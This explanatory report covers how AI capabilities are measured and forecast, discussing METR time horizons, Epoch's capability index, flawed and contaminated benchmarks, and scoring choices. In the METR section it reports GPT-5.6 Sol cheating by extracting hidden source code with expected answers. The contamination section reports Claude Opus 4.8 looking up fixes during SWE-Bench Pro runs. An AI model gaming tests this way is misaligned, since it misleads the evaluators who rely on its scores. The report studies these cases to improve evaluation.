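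By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next month, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number, because the result depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

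| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a hidden answer. Leaving out those runs avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

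The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. At the fast rate of one doubling every 89 days, this is 13 months of progress, and at the slow rate of one every 196 days, it is two and a half years. The results can't show whether models reached a 40-hour horizon by August 2026, as the fast rate predicts. METR did not regard any of the three values as robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend, which can't reveal a sudden jump when testers use it in place of a measurement.

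METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, and more open-ended ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

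### Does human time measure difficulty?

Across METR's original suite, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. The relationship is strong, but the suite runs from one-second questions to 30-hour projects, so it is unsurprising that models succeed less often on the projects. Success varies a lot among tasks of similar length.

The relationship also depends on the kind of task. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that models fail some tasks that take people only moments, such as simple spatial reasoning problems. Claude had the same difficulty with the floor switches in Pokémon Red, so the length of the game would have been a poor predictor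 of when a model would first finish it.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues compared how long METR's own software maintainers and skilled contractors new to the code took to solve real problems in that software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employer who estimates the length of a job from how fast her experienced staff work will expect too much of the model.

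### Do tidy tasks represent real work?

METR's tasks are less messy than real jobs. They come with clear instructions, and a program can check nearly all the answers. The tasks seldom change while the model is working, they involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources were limited or the situation changed. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that holds for ordinary jobs, tidy tasks overstate the horizon but give about the right doubling time. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison left out work that only a person can judge.

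The November update adds some tasks that are hard to check quickly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by reinforcement on millions of programs because a computer can quickly check whether each one runs, but they have no comparable way to check whether a research direction is good. Models may therefore improve faster on tasks that are easy to check.

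Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is already large and growing. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks eight months after METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

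Some of the difference in level may arise because OpenAI and METR based task lengths on different people. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, a task it counted as two hours might take METR's contractors ten hours or more.

We can roughly estimate the growth rate by fitting METR's curve to the two results for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two results are far too few to test the curve, and both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation shows how people can draw such different conclusions from the same results. Naam focuses on 80% success and finds that OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Someone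 who looked at 50% success would see growth faster than METR's long-run trend.

### Is success half the time good enough?

METR uses the 50% horizon because it can measure it most precisely. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

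Whether a 50% chance of success is useful depends on c, the hours a person needs to instruct the model and check its work. If the person would need t hours to do the task alone, trying the model first saves time on average when c is less than the chance of success times t. For a four-hour task and a 50% chance, c must be less than two hours. A programmer who can run an automatic test may need ten minutes. Someone who has to verify a legal argument line by line may need most of the four hours, and a missed mistake could far outweigh any time saved.

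In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. This suggests forecasters could use the 50% trend and add a delay for more demanding work. At 207 days per doubling, a fivefold difference is a delay of about 16 months. But the 80% trend only weakly confirms the 50% trend, because METR derives both horizons from the same curve, which has only two parameters. OpenAI's results also suggest that the two horizons can diverge in real work.

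### Are long tasks just chains of short ones?

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Even so, a long task might be hard for models mainly because they have more chances to make a fatal mistake.

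Suppose the risk of such a mistake is the same in every minute of human work. Then success has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon (log 0.8/log 0.5). For Opus 4.5, the actual figure was 9%. METR's fitted curve also gives a 31% chance of success on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, rather than 6%. Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant risk implies, and the fitted curve falls much more slowly on long ones.

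The gentle slope METR found doesn't rule out chains. If some tasks carry a high risk of failure per minute and others almost none, short high-risk tasks can fail while long low-risk ones succeed, and averaging over them gives a gentle slope. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others of the same length, which suggests that tasks do differ in this way. METR also tried a curve from survival analysis, which lets the risk change as a task goes on, and it predicted unseen results about as well as the usual curve.

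If long tasks are mostly chains of steps, a model can double its horizon by halving its rate of fatal mistakes, without learning to do anything new. The transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read give this some support. In a sample of about 30 failed runs by each model, GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, while o1 did so in two. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures. Recovering from mistakes seems to be a large part of progress on long tasks, but a month-long project may also require remembering what was decided weeks ago or noticing that the goal has changed. METR's original suite had no tasks that long.

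### Recording more than time

According to a proposal from May 2026, no single feature of a task will capture its difficulty. A feature used for forecasting should be measurable before AI can do the task, be easy to understand, follow a stable trend, and account for most of what makes a task hard. The time a task takes humans does well on the first three criteria but probably not on the last. If vague two-hour tasks are harder for models than clear ones, and test designers mostly collect clear ones, the estimated horizon will be too long.

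The proposal would have testers record several features of each task:

- how long it takes a person alone, and a person working with AI
- how much the labour costs, and how much someone would pay for the result
- how long the work takes from start to finish in the real world
- how much information a person has to give the AI along the way

Researchers could then check which features predict success and look for patterns in the tasks that the predictions get wrong.

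The proposal highlights the combined cost of human and AI labour as a possible replacement for human time. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour spends six hours on a task and uses $150 worth of AI, the task costs $750. METR's method requires people to work without AI on most tasks, which few programmers now want to do for days at a time. A cost measure would let them work as they normally do. It would also cover projects that several people share, and it would give an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

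The main difficulty is that AI keeps getting cheaper and better, so the same task might cost $750 this year and $200 next year. The proposal is to keep separate sets of tasks for different dates, each with the costs at the time. This avoids mixing old and new prices, but a forecaster would still have to connect the sets to get a long trend.

Cost may not be enough either. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, records what clients paid, and the price of a job did not predict whether models could do it. One of the METR paper's main authors still doesn't know why. Combined cost might do better because it measures the work that went into a task rather than what a client paid, but that needs testing. A forecast based on eight features would also be harder to interpret and probably less robust, whereas almost anyone can imagine a task that takes a day.

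## How are many benchmarks combined into one index?

METR can put easy and hard tasks on one scale because it knows, or estimates, how long each takes a person. Most benchmarks don't include human completion times, and each is useful for only a few years. Language models from 2020 would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent ones get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, the collection of pronoun problems. Neither benchmark can measure how much models improved over that period.

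*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Linking two tests through one model

The method applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α (alpha) is the slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

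Suppose model A, from 2022, scored 50% on an easy test, and model C, from 2026, scored 50% on a hard one. Neither model took the other's test, so the two scores can't be compared. But model B, from 2024, scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one.

This example sets both slopes to 1 and the easy test's difficulty to 0. Model A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0. Model B scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 4, and so is C's capability. The formula can now fill in the missing scores.

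| Model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% (predicted) |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 50% |

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. If we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes, the predictions would stay the same. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

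The example also assumed we knew the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, B's 12% would put it only one unit below that test, and C's capability would be 3. Estimating the slopes requires more overlap than one model can provide. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with three or fewer results.

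### The index and its margins of error

The ECI drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from independent leaderboards or the companies that made the models. Companies may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit this bias.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which estimates a range of plausible ECI values for each model. The published ECI is the average of these values, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores near zero or 100% provide little information about its capability.

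The table gives some of the models that set records, from Epoch AI's September edition, before the change.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
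| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so the index can't tell us which of those models is more capable.

Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, gives the November 2026 record as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. It puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in the September table. Epoch AI re-estimates every model whenever it adds data, and it also changed its method for this edition. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 24 points to 28 although neither model had changed, so these revisions may also explain some of the record's rise from 162.5 to 174. Forecasters should therefore compare scores only within the same edition.

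### What ten points mean

A ten-point gain affects each benchmark differently. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, the grid puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Epoch AI published the scores for 140 and 150 in the table below, and the other scores are calculated from the formula.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
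|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Going from 140 to 150 on the index adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, but going from 160 to 170 adds only about 4 on ARC-AGI because the score is already near its maximum. Each ten-point increase in the index, regardless of the starting point, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about eight on ARC-AGI and a little over two on WeirdML.

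The scale is linear in this sense because of the formula Epoch AI chose. *General capability*, a critique of attempts to measure capability, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Epoch AI agrees that other things we care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

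### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a date when the best models' capabilities began to rise at a different rate. They found one in April 2024, when growth went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. Epoch AI estimated that growth on the ECI scale was about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after.

When Ho and colleagues ran this search on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real doubling of the rate of progress, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, enough to raise a forecaster's probability from 20% to 40%. The 2024 change was also slightly below their threshold of a doubling, at 1.95-fold.

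Later evidence makes the speed-up more convincing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. These three measures overlap because the ECI includes mathematics and programming benchmarks, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

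The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, and companies may not have trained their models for those conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, so they could easily have missed a change.

There may have been another acceleration since. According to Globaia, METR found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index before October 2025, and about 29 a year since then. Including other companies' models reduced the estimated speed-up from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold.

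Epoch AI's September table suggests that some of this was Anthropic catching up. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was three points behind GPT-5. It then rose about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 took the lead. The record across all companies kept rising at about 14 points a year. The two indices may also measure different things. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks, and that Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics.

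### How much do the benchmarks have in common?

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The general factor is the one underlying dimension that accounts for much of this correlation.

Ho and colleagues tested their formula by hiding some of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the hidden scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. But part of that variation is the difference between easy and hard benchmarks. Looking at one benchmark at a time removes that difference. Capability then accounted for an average of 71% of the differences between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

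These percentages are high partly because the models differ so much, from small ones released in 2023 to GPT-5. As with the pelican drawings, general capability would account for much less of the variation among leading models from the same few months.

The newest models can differ a lot on a single benchmark. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same ECI (161.6 and 161.1), but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that gap.

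Some of the remaining differences are systematic. Ho and colleagues describe Greg Burnham's analysis of mostly the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was roughly general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", because Claude models tend to be strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

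The results also depend on which benchmarks go into the index. When Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, randomly removing some benchmarks each time, the estimated growth rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, with a median of 0.54. The rate was 0.55 with all the benchmarks included. They also worried that companies might train for popular benchmarks, but models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies advertise than on ones they don't. That difference equals two or three months of progress and could be due to chance.

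Neither check covers work that no benchmark in the collection tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI.

### Why a single canary can say anything about other tasks

The same correlation makes a canary task informative. If every task needed its own unrelated skill, finishing Pokémon Red would be no evidence that a model could do other tasks.

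Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model's ECI is equally likely to be 155 or 165. Her canary task has a difficulty of 160 and the same slope as ARC-AGI. A model at 155 would pass it 26% of the time and a model at 165 would pass it 74% of the time, so a pass raises her probability that the model's ECI is 165 from 50% to 74%. It also raises her probability that the model will pass a different task of the same difficulty and slope from 50% to about 62%.

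The second prediction improves less because the information bears on the other task only through general capability. If that task depended entirely on separate skills, the prediction wouldn't improve at all. "Claudiness" also affects the prediction. Claude models are often better at programming than their other scores would suggest, so if one is the first to pass a programming canary, that is weaker evidence about its vision than about its general capability.

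### Other ways to extrapolate

A forecaster can fit an S-shaped curve to a benchmark's past scores, which assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow at a steady rate. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 scored about 16% in July 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in late November, so the odds roughly tripled in four and a half months. At that rate, a model would have scored about 80% by July 2026, compared with 74% if scores had followed a straight line. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, 12 points above the S-curve forecast.

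The trend in the index predicted later scores well over a similar period. A straight line fitted to the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14 points a year. It predicts the next seven records, up to Claude Fable 5, with an average error of one ECI point. This test is slightly generous because Epoch AI estimated the earlier models' scores together with the later ones. A straight line also predicts poorly when the trend changes. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have been too low for the following year.

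Simple benchmarks can also help predict results on expensive ones. Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons from other benchmark scores, using about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the rest to test it. Their index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath did best, at 97%, but on only about ten models, so this could easily be luck.

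Another approach is to predict performance from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen that found benchmark scores moderately predictable from compute. In Ho and colleagues' own data, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 ECI points, within a family of models trained by the same recipe.

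Forecasting capability from compute alone is difficult because training methods improve. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, so a forecast from compute alone would have ranked it well below Grok 4. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year, which adds some 7 ECI points a year even if companies never use more compute. They are very unsure of the rate, because their estimates from three families of models ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold one.

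### Tasks that no model can do yet

Erdil (2025) argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, that all such extrapolation works for tasks that models can already partly do but misleads people about tasks that models can't do at all. He points to AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included none of the abilities that seemed most important nine years later, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Economists of the late 2010s described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, because that was what it did best at the time.

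Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect, and assumed automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but expects most of AI's economic value to come from tasks it could not yet perform.

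For those tasks, he would start from the amount of computation the human brain needs. By his estimate, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and leading AI systems had recently passed that amount in training. Developers lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find it, and he estimates that the AI industry has used up to 10³⁰ in total so far. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each of the 15 tenfold steps between those totals, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because his model may be wrong, but says the true probability should be significantly higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

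This way of thinking has had some success in predicting the order in which AI masters tasks. Erdil expects AI to do best where people lack a highly efficient algorithm of their own, so it should master science and mathematics before movement and perception. The experts surveyed in 2016 expected the opposite order, with laundry-folding robots arriving decades before AI that could match the best Putnam students.

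The strongest reply is that most of Erdil's examples are of people extrapolating a list of abilities or the score on a single benchmark, and an index is neither. As models improve, Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks and keep the same scale. Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 99%, which nobody could have predicted from the early scores. But the ECI record had been rising at a steady rate for well over a year, and extrapolating it would have led someone to expect models to master many things they had never done before. Erdil's 20% depends almost entirely on his assumption that each tenfold step is equally likely to succeed, for which he has no data. He also accepts extrapolation for the next few years.

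But the reply doesn't help a forecaster predict which new tasks models will master, or when. She would need to know each task's difficulty, which the formula can't estimate when every model scores zero. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. The same applies to any canary task that every model fails. The first model to pass it sets an upper limit on how capable a model has to be to pass, though only a loose one if that model was lucky.

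Canary tasks can also cover work that the benchmarks leave out, such as moving a finished article onto a publishing platform without inventing the footnotes. A forecaster can try a short canary task on the day a model comes out, whereas a new model needs several benchmark results before it can have an ECI. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detecting a doubling in the rate of progress took two to three months of new models. If a model whose index score is on trend passes one canary early, that task was probably easier than the forecaster thought, but if it passes several unrelated ones early, she has reason to suspect a change that the index does not yet show.

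## What keeps a test informative, and what spoils it?

An early pass suggests faster progress only if the test is sound, because the model may have looked up the answer. A long run of failures may mean only that the task is impossible. Leading benchmarks have had both problems, and these problems are even harder to spot in a single canary task because there are no other results to compare it with.

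### Choosing questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions on more than a hundred subjects, from hummingbird anatomy to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered prizes of up to $5,000. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The first version of the exam had 3,000 questions.

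The models Phan and colleagues tested all scored below 10%, with GPT-4o at 3.3% and o1 at 9.1%. The researchers acknowledge that these low scores were "partially by design". Suppose a model takes 100 candidate questions. It always gets 40 right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other ten. This time it gets five of those ten right, so it scores 45%. The filter keeps the 55 questions it got wrong. If the same model takes those again, it will probably get two or three right and score about 5%.

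Suppose a second model also gets 45 of the 100 right, but ten of those are questions the first model got wrong. It scores 10 out of 55, or 18%. The score has roughly quadrupled, although the second model is no better than the first. The size of this effect varies, because a new model may share the old ones' weaknesses. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and scored only 7.8%.

Phan and colleagues thought it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The later version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), omits this forecast and reports a highest score of 25.3%, by GPT-5. It doesn't include Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which came out in the last weeks of 2025, but either would have had to roughly double GPT-5's score to pass 50%. The forecast seems to have been too high, unlike those for MATH and the Mathematical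 Olympiad, which badly underestimated progress.

The filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong key and nearly all of those questions got through, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Human reviewers could catch some of them, but didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later asked the public to report errors, and the final version has 2,500 questions.

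### Tasks that nobody can pass

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an earlier one. In the six months before February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a plateau.

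For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so a correct repair that gave the function a different name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests checked repairs to three.

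If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A score of 74.9% would then mean passing 90% of the sound problems, and 80.9% would mean passing 97%. Failures on sound problems would have fallen by about two-thirds, while the published failure rate fell by only a quarter. Models were still improving quickly, but the score had little room left to rise.

These flaws are especially troubling for anyone choosing a canary task, because as models improve, flawed tasks make up a growing share of the ones they still fail. The 82 flawed problems were 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the problems that o3 had trouble with. A forecaster who picked a canary from the problems o3 had trouble with would probably have picked a flawed one.

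OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

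Errors in tasks can raise a model's score as well as limit it. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. One reason is that some tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete repair. For 9.4% of all the tasks, this was the engineers' most common choice of main fault.

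Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. FrontierMath has hundreds of difficult, mostly private problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the original 50 needed correction or removal. If all 19 had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 62% on the original version. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

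### Answers that leak

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced the option, so its training data probably contained information about the change.

OpenAI looked for more contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

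A model can also look up an answer during the test. A post by Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Tasks where the model looked up the answer accounted for about 55 percentage points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't look answers up. The model could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks on its own, unless it remembered the answers from training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions.

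Test designers have three main ways to prevent or detect contamination:

- **Private questions.** OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. That is 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others, so there was no sign of an unfair advantage, though eight successes are too few to rule one out. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice errors.
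- **Fresh questions.** In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have just solved but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that in its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Thirty referees had to read 39 submissions, and they would have to do similar work for every new system.
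- **Variants.** A tester can change the details of a question and see whether the score falls. Castillo's other animals and vehicles did this for the pelican prompt, and Humanity's First Exam includes three variants of each question. A drop suggests memorisation only if the variants are as difficult as the original.

Of these results, Cursor's most clearly shows how much access to answers can raise a score, because the tasks stayed the same. But it measures only the effect of looking answers up, since blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

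### Partial credit or all or nothing

AA-Briefcase tests whether AI agents can do office work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks and thousands of files in total. The agent produces documents such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos, and graders check each one against a list of criteria.

Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

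As with tasks that have many steps, a model can meet most of the criteria and still almost never complete a task. If each task had 20 independent criteria, a model with an 84% chance of meeting each one would complete only 3% of tasks.

An all-or-nothing score of 3% on 91 tasks is only about three tasks, so one or two lucky results could noticeably change it. Partial credit is therefore the better guide to progress for now, but it can mislead if some criteria matter more than others. A report with neat headings and the wrong sales figure may meet most of the criteria and still be useless. The all-or-nothing score is closer to what an employer needs, though 100% isn't necessarily the right comparison, because a professional might also miss a criterion now and then.

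Artificial Analysis combines the share of criteria met with ratings of analysis and presentation into one Elo score. The score shows which model does better, but not whether any of the work is good enough to use. For a separate data analysis benchmark, Artificial Analysis runs every task five times and counts it as solved only if all five answers are correct.

### A range of difficulty

Even with fair scoring, results on a benchmark can jump as suddenly as results on a single task if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The table applies the item response formula, with a discrimination of 2, to a model whose ability rises by one unit a year. In the first benchmark, every task has a difficulty of 0. In the second, equal numbers of tasks have difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

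| Year | Ability | Score if all tasks are equally hard | Score if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 2 | −2 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | −1 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 88% | 60% |
| 6 | 2 | 98% | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 99.8% | 80% |

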